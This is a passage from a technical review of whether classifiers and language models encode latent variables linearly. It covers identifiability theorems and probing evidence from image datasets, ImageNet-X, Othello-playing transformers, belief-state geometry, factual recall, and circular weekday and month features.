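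The "positions" in MPI 3D are the angles of two joints in the robot arm that holds the object. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced the dataset, reports that each joint moves through 180 degrees in 40 equal steps. If a joint swings the object from far left to far right, the object's horizontal position is proportional to the sine of the angle from the middle. Over this range the sine has a correlation of 0.99 with the angle, so a network that encoded true position linearly would score almost as well as one that encoded the angle linearly. But if a joint lifts the object over the top and down the other side, the object's height rises and then falls, and its correlation with the angle is zero. Some of the lower scores for MPI 3D may therefore reflect the choice of variable rather than a failure of the network.

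### The labels carry no information about position

These results do not support Reizinger and colleagues' theorem, although their paper presents them as support. They could support it only if the category labels depended on the variables that the probes recovered, and how the datasets were built rules this out.

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 pictures, one for every combination of three shapes, six scales, 40 orientations, and 32 positions in each direction. At any given position, a third of the pictures show a square, a third an ellipse and a third a heart, so knowing the position doesn't help to predict the shape. Shapes 3D also contains every combination of its variables once, and MPI 3D includes all combinations of its seven variables. The 48,600 pictures in smallNORB show each of 50 toys under every combination of six lighting conditions, nine elevations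 and 18 azimuths, so elevation is independent of category there too.

Position therefore doesn't affect the log-odds between shapes, so in Zhou and Klindt's version of the theorem a probe can read it only from the unconstrained remainder $\nu(z)$. Three shapes can fix at most two dimensions of the representation, leaving at least 510 of the 512 free for this remainder. Reizinger and colleagues' own version would cover position only if the class vectors differed along the position direction, which they don't here.

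The scores also provide some evidence against the idea that solving the classification task recovers the other variables. The ResNet18 predicted the category better than the three-layer network did in five of the six datasets (both were perfect on Shapes 3D), but it was worse at predicting scale in dSprites and elevation in Cars 3D and smallNORB. This evidence is weak because the two architectures differ in many other ways.

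A more direct test would keep the dSprites pictures but assign each one to one of several classes at random, with log-odds that are linear in position and scale. The result could then be compared with that from ordinary shape labels. The theorem predicts a linear encoding of position with the random labels, but makes no prediction for the shape labels.

### Other explanations for the high scores

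Some of the information is already close to linear in the pixels. In dSprites, a white shape sits on a black background. Suppose we weight each pixel by its horizontal distance from the centre of the frame and add up the results. The total is the shape's area times its position $p$, measured from the centre. If the area $a$ is independent of $p$, the correlation between this total and the position is

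$$\mathrm{corr}(ap,\, p) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}}.$$

The six scales run from 0.5 to 1 in equal steps, and area grows with the square of the scale. If all three shapes had equal areas, the correlation would be about 0.92. The exact match with the reported pixel score is partly luck, because the areas differ and a fitted decoder can use better weights. Still, the calculation shows that position in dSprites is already close to linearly decodable from the pixels, before a network processes them.

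This doesn't explain azimuth in Shapes 3D, where the pixels score 0.04. A nonlinear transformation is necessary there, but an untrained one may be enough. Reizinger and colleagues' DisLib results include no untrained networks, so they don't show whether training raised the scores, lowered them or left them unchanged. Training could plausibly have lowered them, as it usually did for untargeted features in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments.

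A ResNet's architecture should, if anything, make position harder to recover, because its convolutions apply the same weights everywhere in the picture and its last step before the head averages each feature over all locations. Moving an object still changes the representation, because filters near the border overlap the padding around the picture and the network skips locations as it shrinks the image. Without these two effects, the representation would stay the same. The differences they create seem to be enough for a probe to recover position in pictures as simple as those in dSprites.

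A network may also need an object's position to work out its category. *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) examined networks that process the same image over several time steps and sort images into 20 categories with 81.2% accuracy. Linear readouts of the object's location, scale and orientation improved over the time steps, so the networks were extracting this information. The paper argues that these variables guide the processing that leads to the category. This is plausible, because a network that has to find an object among clutter before recognising it can use the object's location, even if the label doesn't depend on location. The theorem considers only the finished mapping from latents to labels, not these intermediate steps.

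A digit-recognition network in *Visualizing and Understanding Vision System* (2020) also encoded variables it wasn't given as targets. Position was the easiest to predict from its neurons, followed by size and then orientation within the picture. But the network also reconstructed the digits, which requires position, so this result doesn't show what training on labels alone would produce.

### What variation in the training pictures does

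The best experiment on the cause changes the training images while keeping the task the same. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) rendered single objects from 117 categories at random positions and angles against random backgrounds. They trained convolutional networks to estimate one kind of variable, such as the object's distance, rotation or category. A non-target variable varied fully in the training images for some networks and less for others. They compared how well linear decoders could read that variable at each layer.

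Variables that the networks weren't trained to estimate were generally easier to read from the intermediate layers if they varied more in the training pictures. For example, networks that learned to estimate distance encoded category better if their training pictures included many categories. Networks that learned category encoded position better in their intermediate layers if objects had appeared in many places.

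In the last two layers of the category-trained networks, however, more variation in position made position less decodable. One of those layers is the averaged representation that feeds the linear head, the only representation that the theorem covers. This fits with the labels not requiring the network to keep position at that stage. It also resembles Hermann and Lampinen's finding that untargeted features became less decodable towards the head.

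Xie and colleagues suggest that a network may have to learn something about the whole scene in order to estimate one part of it. For example, an object's angle of rotation is defined relative to a standard view, which depends on what the object is. They acknowledge that the link between position and category is less obvious. Some of the effect in the intermediate layers could have a simpler explanation. Testing whether a decoder can read category requires pictures from several categories. A network trained on only one category hasn't seen most of those objects, so its features may be poor for them in general.

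The similarity between the networks' internal representations is consistent with the decoding results. Xie and colleagues compared networks trained on different targets using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of pictures as similar. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different targets were often as similar as networks trained on the same target from different random starting weights. They diverged in the last few layers, with the networks trained on rotation diverging the most. Much of what a probe finds in the earlier layers may therefore depend more on the pictures and the architecture than on the labels.

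### Position and size in the primate brain

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Textbooks describe its task as recognising objects. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) used recordings from macaques that viewed objects on varying backgrounds. An object's size, horizontal position and vertical position were all easier to decode linearly from V4 than from raw pixels, and easier still from IT. The analysis treated each object category separately and then averaged the results, so a decoder couldn't have succeeded just by recognising the category.

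Recording more neurons could also produce such an increase, because a linear decoder does better with more inputs. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) analyzed recordings from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, taken while monkeys viewed 64 objects whose size, angle and position varied independently. To control for the number of inputs, it also projected the IT responses and pixels down to 88 dimensions, and the results were the same.

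These findings show that a system that recognises objects can also make position more explicit as processing goes on. Learning to categorise may not be the cause, since a monkey also has to reach for things and avoid them. It is also hard to infer the task from the representation. In Xie and colleagues' study, networks trained to estimate only distance predicted recordings from the ventral stream nearly as well as networks trained on 117 categories, scoring 0.399 and 0.412 on a scale from 0 to 1.

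### Photographs from ImageNet

Reizinger and colleagues also probed two networks trained on photographs, a ResNet50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Nobody knows the true latent variables of a photograph, so they used ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations for ImageNet pictures. Each annotation is a yes-or-no judgement of whether the picture is atypical in some respect, such as being darker than usual.

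They fitted logistic regressions on 70% of the pictures and tested them on the rest. Some annotations applied to fewer than 1% of pictures, so they resampled the data to balance positive and negative examples, which made chance accuracy 50%. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They also fitted decoders on untrained versions of both networks and on the pixels, after using a random projection to reduce each picture from 150,528 numbers to 2,048. Seventeen variables and five sources of features made 85 tests, so they required a p-value below about 0.0006 for significance.

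Decoders for the trained networks did significantly better than chance on most variables, including shape and texture. Decoding was slightly better from the ResNet50 than from the ViT-B/16, possibly because the ResNet50's representation has 2,048 dimensions and the ViT's has 768. Some variables, such as "darker" and "brighter", could also be decoded from untrained networks or from pixels, which is expected because brightness is close to a weighted sum of pixels.

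The significance tests compare each decoder with chance, but the comparison with the untrained network matters more for the theorem. The p-values are probably too small, because the ten seeds resample the same photographs and so aren't independent. A yes-or-no variable is also a weak test of linearity, because a decoder only has to find a boundary between two groups, and the representation could curve in any way on either side of it.

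Unlike in dSprites, the annotations in ImageNet-X may depend on the class. If photographs of some animals are more often dark or show an unusual pose, a decoder can partly predict the annotation by recognising the animal. An experimenter could measure this by predicting each annotation from the class label alone. Such a dependence would also mean that the labels carry some information about these variables, so the theorem might apply to them. Reizinger and colleagues describe the evidence as supportive only, because the annotated factors are probably not the true latent variables.

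### Does generalising to new combinations require a linear code?

To study linear codes, Uselis and colleagues start with a linear readout that is trained on only some combinations of concepts, such as a cat on a person, and must work on all of them, including a person on a cat.

Their conclusion that such a readout needs a linear, orthogonal code depends on a strict definition of success. The readout must classify every combination correctly, with the same predicted probabilities, whichever admissible set of examples it was trained on. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, the admissible sets can be all those with $2^{k-1}+1$ of the $2^k$ combinations, or sets that each contain one combination and the $k$ others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, each set has 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first case and 11 in the second.

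The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear boundary can separate two classes, training with the logistic loss moves the boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which depends only on the examples nearest to it. If the predictions have to stay the same for every training set, all the examples must be equally near. Changing the object's position then can't move its representation closer to or further from the boundary for size, so each concept adds a fixed step, and the steps for different concepts are at right angles.

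Parallel steps don't guarantee that a readout will correctly classify a kind of object missing from its training data. In a small example, making an object large adds $(2, 0)$ to its representation, and moving it from left to right adds $(2, 2)$. The means are at $(2, 1)$ for large-right, $(0, -1)$ for large-left, $(0, 1)$ for small-right and $(-2, -1)$ for small-left, so the parallelism score is 1. Suppose a readout for size is trained on every kind except large-left. The nearest examples on opposite sides are $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line through $(1, 0)$. Large-left falls on the "small" side of this line, so the readout misclassifies it. If the four means formed a square, the same procedure would correctly classify the missing kind, whichever one it was.

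The identifiability theorem allows the network to multiply the latents by any invertible matrix, so it permits this slanted arrangement as well as the square. It therefore doesn't guarantee generalisation in Uselis and colleagues' sense. Their argument describes the code a network would need to generalise perfectly, but doesn't explain why training would produce it. They note that current systems often fail on unusual combinations.

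Uselis and colleagues measured how close existing networks come, using versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures without labels. None is an ordinary classifier. For each value of each concept, they averaged the representations of all pictures that shared it, then checked how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual representations. This measure is a form of reverse $R^2$, restricted to the directions that linear probes use and rescaled so that a few strong directions don't dominate.

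The trained networks scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a network with random weights, and they scored higher on each dataset. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained networks, compared with 0.32 in the random network. So training had moved these networks towards the predicted geometry, but a sum of separate parts still left around half the variance unexplained.

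Across many networks, those with higher additive scores also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on unseen combinations. The random network had the lowest score and the lowest accuracy. The trend held when they varied the share of combinations used for training. Larger and better-trained networks may have both higher additive scores and higher accuracy, so the correlation can't separate the effect of additivity from that of general quality.

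A network can have a high additive score without encoding a continuous variable along a straight line. The method gives each of the 32 horizontal positions in dSprites its own vector, and these vectors could trace any curve. For continuous and ordered concepts, Uselis and colleagues found that up to four principal components, and often no more than two, captured the vectors, whereas a straight line would need only one.

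## Does the theory extend to networks that predict the next token?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far (the context). Formally, this is the same task as classifying pictures, with the context in place of the picture and each token in the vocabulary as a class. If $f(x)$ is the representation of the context $x$ and $u_y$ is the head's row for token $y$, the log-odds of $y$ against $y'$ are again $(u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot f(x)$.

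Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition requires more classes than the representation has dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't meet it, but Nielsen and colleagues point out that language models meet it easily. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, many times the number of dimensions in its representation.

The large vocabulary makes it harder to meet a different condition, that the representation has at least as many dimensions as the number of independent directions in which the true log-odds between tokens vary. With 50,000 tokens, there could be up to 49,999 such directions. If the representation has too few dimensions, Zhou and Klindt's theorem suggests that the best encoder is nonlinear. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *All or None* that even an arbitrarily large representation might not reproduce the distribution of real text exactly.

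### Tokens that never follow

Predicting the next token still involves nearly certain labels, even though several words could usually come next. Most of the vocabulary never follows a given context, so the log-odds against those tokens are infinite.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, analyzed next-token prediction using the unconstrained features model, which treats each context's representation as a free vector. They assumed at least as many dimensions as tokens and a weight penalty that shrinks to zero. Among the tokens that follow a context, the optimal log-odds match the observed frequencies. The scores of tokens that never follow it keep falling relative to the others, so the representations grow without limit. Their direction ends up depending only on which tokens can come next, not on how often each does.

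For example, suppose "mat" and "floor" are the only words that ever follow two contexts. "Mat" is nine times as common as "floor" after the first context, and the two words are equally common after the second. The network's representations of the two contexts converge on the same direction. The difference between the ratios is encoded in a component that stays finite while the rest of the representation grows, so that component makes up a shrinking share of the whole. This resembles neural collapse, with sets of possible next tokens in place of classes.

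Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on a four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens, 128 dimensions and about 400 distinct contexts. The angles between the trained representations closely resembled the angles calculated from the data. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, and most long contexts occur only once in their training data, so the same geometry may not appear there.

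### Concepts as latent variables

Connecting a language model's representation to latent variables requires an account of how those variables generate text. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) represents these variables as yes-or-no concepts such as "royal" and "female". Each combination of concepts has its own token. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so both "king" and "queen" could follow.

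Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the head's rows for two tokens that differ only in concept $i$, where $c$ stands for the values of all the other concepts. Suppose that in every context that leaves concept $i$ open, the model gives the two tokens the same log-odds as the concept has overall:

$$f(x) \cdot \Delta_c = \log \frac{p(C_i = 1)}{p(C_i = 0)}.$$

Because the right side doesn't depend on $c$, subtracting the equations for two settings $c$ and $c'$ gives $f(x) \cdot (\Delta_c - \Delta_{c'}) = 0$. The vector from "king" to "queen" therefore equals the vector from "man" to "woman", apart from any components orthogonal to $f(x)$ for every context $x$ that leaves gender undetermined. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict for real language.

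Jiang and colleagues add a second argument that doesn't need matching log-odds. When a context settles gender, tokens of the wrong gender have probability zero. The log-odds argument then fails, but training keeps increasing the log-odds against those tokens. They study a simplified problem with one concept and two contexts, one for each gender, so every pair of tokens has to separate the same two context vectors. Gradient descent on an exponential loss converges on the direction that separates them with the widest margin. This direction is the same for every pair, so the steps are parallel. The proof covers only this simplified problem. A second theorem covers training that also changes the context vectors, but it assumes that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long.

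In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, steps for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.997 in the head. Every context and token had its own free vector, so these simulations don't show whether an encoder could extract the concepts from text. In the language model LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues compared the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages with the directions for 27 concepts in the head. The difference aligned best with the directions for related concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

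The theorem of Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, concerns the encoder itself. They assume that discrete concepts $c$ generate both the context and the next token, which are independent of each other given $c$. Different concepts may produce the same text. Bayes' rule then gives, for every setting $c$ that is possible given $x$ and $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid c) + \log p(c \mid x) - \log p(c \mid x, y).$$

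Averaging over $c$ with weights $p(c \mid y)$, and subtracting the result for a reference token $y_0$, gives

$$(u_y - u_{y_0}) \cdot f(x) = \sum_c \big[p(c \mid y) - p(c \mid y_0)\big] \log p(c \mid x) + \text{constant} - R.$$

The remainder $R$ comes from the terms $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. If it is negligible and the head's rows are varied enough, we can solve for the representation:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big]_c + b.$$

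The representation is thus linear in the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context, not in the concepts themselves. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million possible settings, each with its own log-probability, and $A$ has to compress all of these into a few thousand dimensions.

To make $R$ small, Liu and colleagues assume that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that swapping one next token for another hardly changes $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. They also require the distributions $p(c \mid y)$ to differ very little between the tokens used in the proof. But these differences are also the weights on $\log p(c \mid x)$, so making them small shrinks the signal along with the error.

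In simulations, linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately when more observed variables made the text more informative about them. Liu and colleagues also used matched word pairs to compute a direction and fit a linear classifier for each of 27 concepts. In several families of language models, each classifier's weights aligned with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. This test is weak because the classifiers were fitted on the same pairs that defined the directions and because, as Lee and colleagues note in discussing similar results, even random directions are nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

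### Properties that equally good models share

Marconato and colleagues make no assumptions about latent variables and ask which linear properties all models with the same next-token probabilities must share. Roeder and colleagues' theorem covers the case where two models have equally many dimensions and the head's rows span them all. Marconato and colleagues drop both requirements and show that two models with identical predictions agree, up to an invertible linear map, on the parts of their representations that affect the predictions. The other parts can differ in any way, as the remainder $\nu(z)$ can in a classifier.

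One property they study is relational linearity. Take a sentence $s$, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a question $q$ about it, such as "What is the written language?" A model represents the question linearly if

$$f(s + q) = A_q f(s) + a_q$$

for every sentence $s$, where $s + q$ is the sentence followed by the question. (The equation only has to hold in the directions relevant to the answer.) A linear probe on the sentence alone can then recover the model's probabilities for the possible answers. If both sides of the equation involve only the parts of the representation that affect predictions, the property holds in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. The theorem therefore explains why different models might share a linear property, but not why any of them has it.

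Parallel directions are less secure. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", within the part of the head that affects predictions, exactly when

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

for every context $s$ and some fixed nonzero $\beta$. Outside that part, the steps can be parallel in one model and not in another with identical predictions. An experimenter could check the equation from a model's outputs without looking inside it.

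Tests on word vectors suggest that exact parallelism is far from universal. To complete "a is to b as c is to what?", an experimenter subtracts the vector for a from the vector for b, adds the difference to the vector for c, and picks the word whose vector points in the direction most similar to the result. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on one set of analogies but under 30% on the larger BATS benchmark. GloVe isn't a next-token predictor, so these theorems don't cover it directly, but the drop shows how much the evidence for parallel directions can depend on the chosen relations.

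These theorems apply only to the last layer, which feeds the linear head. Lee and colleagues point out that in experiments on language models, linear encodings tend to be clearest in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why. Most of the evidence therefore comes from layers that the theory does not cover.

### Reading the board from Othello moves

The true latent variables behind natural text are unknown, but for a list of moves in a board game, we can take them to be the state of the board. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The network saw only lists of moves, never the board or the rules. Its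 top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for linear probes on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time in the best layer. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

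Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labeled each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% to 75.0% |
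| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63.4% to 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% to 99.6% |

The square from the first section explains the difference. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. A disc is "mine" when the product $ct$ is $+1$, and the colour is the product of $ct$ and $t$. If the network encodes ownership and turn along separate fixed directions, a linear probe for colour can't recover this product. The probe can still detect empty squares, so it does better than guessing.

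Their baseline for an untrained network, about 35%, is too low to be useful, since always guessing "empty" would be right about half the time. The interventions are better evidence, because they show that the network uses these directions to choose its moves. In 1,000 test positions, they changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's direction to the activations in each layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an intervention. Li and colleagues' method, which uses gradient descent to change the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, averaged 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding a direction left 0.02 errors.

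The network may also find legal moves by other methods, since from about the middle of the game it often had all of them right in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board. Intervening to change a disc's owner still worked in these late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an intervention. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". It also reports that linear probes succeeded even on a one-layer network.

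The identifiability theorem doesn't predict these results. The network has only 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, so the log-odds determine at most 59 of its 512 dimensions. Describing the full board takes up to 124 numbers: two for each of the 60 squares that can be black, white or empty, and one for each of the four central squares, which are never empty. The log-odds also aren't linear in the state of the squares, because whether a move is legal depends on whole lines of discs. At most, the theorem suggests that the last layer encodes which moves are legal.

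### Beliefs about hidden states

Othello moves determine the board exactly, but most text leaves its latent variables uncertain. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this case with hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal observer keeps a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the hidden states, called a belief, and updates it after each token $x$:

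$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with 64-dimensional activations to predict the next token, then fitted a linear map from its final activations to the beliefs. The map reproduced the fractal, and its error fell during training. When they fitted it on only 20% of the inputs, it also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

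The log-odds argument doesn't quite predict a linear encoding of beliefs. The probability of the next token is $\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}$, a weighted sum of the beliefs, so the log-odds are logarithms of ratios of such sums. How far they are from linear in the beliefs depends on the process. Suppose there are two states and two tokens, and token A has probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. As the belief in the first state goes from 0 to 1, the log-odds of A go from −1.39 to 1.39. At a belief of 0.25 they are −0.62, close to the −0.69 on a straight line. If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the log-odds at 0.25 are −1.07, while the straight line gives −2.30.

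A linear probe can therefore recover beliefs from the log-odds almost perfectly when each token is fairly likely in every state. The log-odds of three tokens also fix only two of the Mess3 network's 64 dimensions, and the other 62 could hold anything that helps a probe correct for the curvature. Liu and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, predicts that the representation is linear in the logarithms of the beliefs. It requires the hidden state to be almost certain given the context and next token, which isn't generally true for Mess3. Comparing probes for beliefs with probes for their logarithms would help distinguish these explanations.

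The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. There are 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same prediction for the next token. With only two tokens, the prediction depends on a single log-odds value, so the last layer doesn't need to distinguish beliefs that give the same prediction. Shai and colleagues found that a linear map couldn't recover the beliefs well from the last layer, as the theory allows, or from any other single layer. It could recover them from the combined activations of all the layers. They suggest that the network keeps the distinctions between beliefs because those distinctions affect its predictions of later tokens.

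Joining the layers also gives the probe many more dimensions. If the representations of the 36 beliefs were as independent as the corners of a tetrahedron, a linear map could assign them any values. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a linear encoder than the Mess3 result. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts this process perfectly without encoding beliefs linearly. This means the trained network's linear encoding must come partly from how it learned. The processes in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For natural language, beliefs would have more dimensions than the network, which would have to compress them.

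### Places, dates and facts

Lee and colleagues describe experiments in which Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes on the language models LLaMA-2 and Pythia to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of works such as books. The probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the layers.

The log-odds argument could account for a linear code for place if the probability of each local word falls off in a bell curve with distance from the place it is associated with, and all the curves have the same width. The log-odds are then linear in latitude and longitude, because the squared terms cancel, as they do for classes with normal noise. The terms cancel only if the widths are equal. Nobody has shown that language has this property, and even if it does, the argument wouldn't cover the middle layers.

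Models encode some facts linearly and not others, and Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked the difference to the training data. They studied relations such as "the capital of" in two sizes of the language model OLMo and in another model, GPT-J. For each relation they approximated the model's computation by

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

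where $s$ is the activation for the subject ("France") in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation that produces the object ("Paris"). They estimated $W$ and $b$ from the model's derivatives on eight examples. To test the approximation, they used it to edit the subject's activation so that the model would name a different object, such as another country's capital. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

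In OLMo, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training data. Its correlations with the separate counts of subjects and objects were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In OLMo's public intermediate versions, relations that passed the threshold early in training were already close to linear.

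We would expect part of this pattern from imperfect training. An error on a rare fact adds little to the average loss, so a network can come close to the minimum while its log-odds for that fact are far from the true ones. But this doesn't explain facts that a model can recall but doesn't encode linearly. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, yet the causality score for this relation was only 44%. On average, a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times. Either the model computes rare relations nonlinearly, or a single linear map doesn't fit all the stars.

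Linearity is linked to frequency strongly enough that a statistical model using the linearity scores could estimate how often an object appeared in OLMo's training data. On relations left out of the fitting, its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the language model's accuracy and confidence were barely better than guessing the average. These are correlations, however, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how consistently people phrase them. To test whether frequency is the cause, an experimenter could train models on the same facts and vary only how often each one appears.

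## Where have nonlinear encodings been found?

A linear map failed for OLMo's rarest facts, but this doesn't show what the model does instead. For a few other variables, researchers have worked out the shape of the code and found that it isn't a straight line. Critics cite these cases against the linear representation hypothesis. The cases count against the identifiability theorem only if they concern both the layer that feeds the head and variables in which the log-odds are linear.

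### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while separate directions for different dog breeds are never active together. To find irreducible features, they grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in calendar order.

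They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They fitted a linear probe that maps the day's activation to a point on a circle, moved the activation to another day's point, and replaced its components outside the circle's plane with their average. In early layers, this pushed the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as swapping the whole activation did. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly.

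If we number the days $k = 0, \dots, 6$, the circle is clearly nonlinear in $k$. A linear probe that sees only the circle can reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.66 for $k$, because the last day lies next to the first. But the circle is exactly linear in $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, where $\theta = 2\pi k/7$. Suppose that each word $w$ is most likely at some angle $\theta_w$ and its score falls off as

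$$\kappa\cos(\theta - \theta_w) = \kappa\,(\cos\theta_w \cos\theta + \sin\theta_w \sin\theta).$$

The log-odds are then linear in the cosine and sine, as in the example of three classes on a circle, and the theorem predicts a circle (or an ellipse, since it allows any invertible matrix). The day's number was a bad choice of variable. Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

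### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A circle suggests a continuous variable, such as time within the week. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they encode time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

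Their intervention is stronger evidence. They gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far outside the circle, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model encodes the time of day, but in a direction almost at right angles to the circle.

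Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations between the days on the circle either. When a prompt divided the model's confidence between two days, the activation moved from one of them towards the centre, and hardly at all around the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a ring. They also found that the model's later layers reacted least to small changes in the activation near each day and most to those in between. That result is harder to interpret, because nobody fully understands what causes these insensitive regions, and part of the pattern comes from the scores of the weekday tokens. Weekdays are also discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently.

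### The circle and the arithmetic

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months using ordinary addition rather than rotation around a circle. Asked for the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

They located the computation at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, copying from the question about August into an addition prompt tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers that were too large by 100 as successes, the transfer worked in over 60% of cases, and it never made the model name a month. A circle of months appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the model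 had already computed the sum.

This seems to conflict with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, but those changed the activation of the day itself, in early layers. The models might read the day or month from a circle and convert it to a number before adding. The two studies also used different models. Showing that a circle exists and affects the answer does not establish how the model calculates with it.

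### Numbers on a spiral

The numbers in those sums have a curved code of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activation for a number $a$ from 0 to 99 with

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^\top,$$

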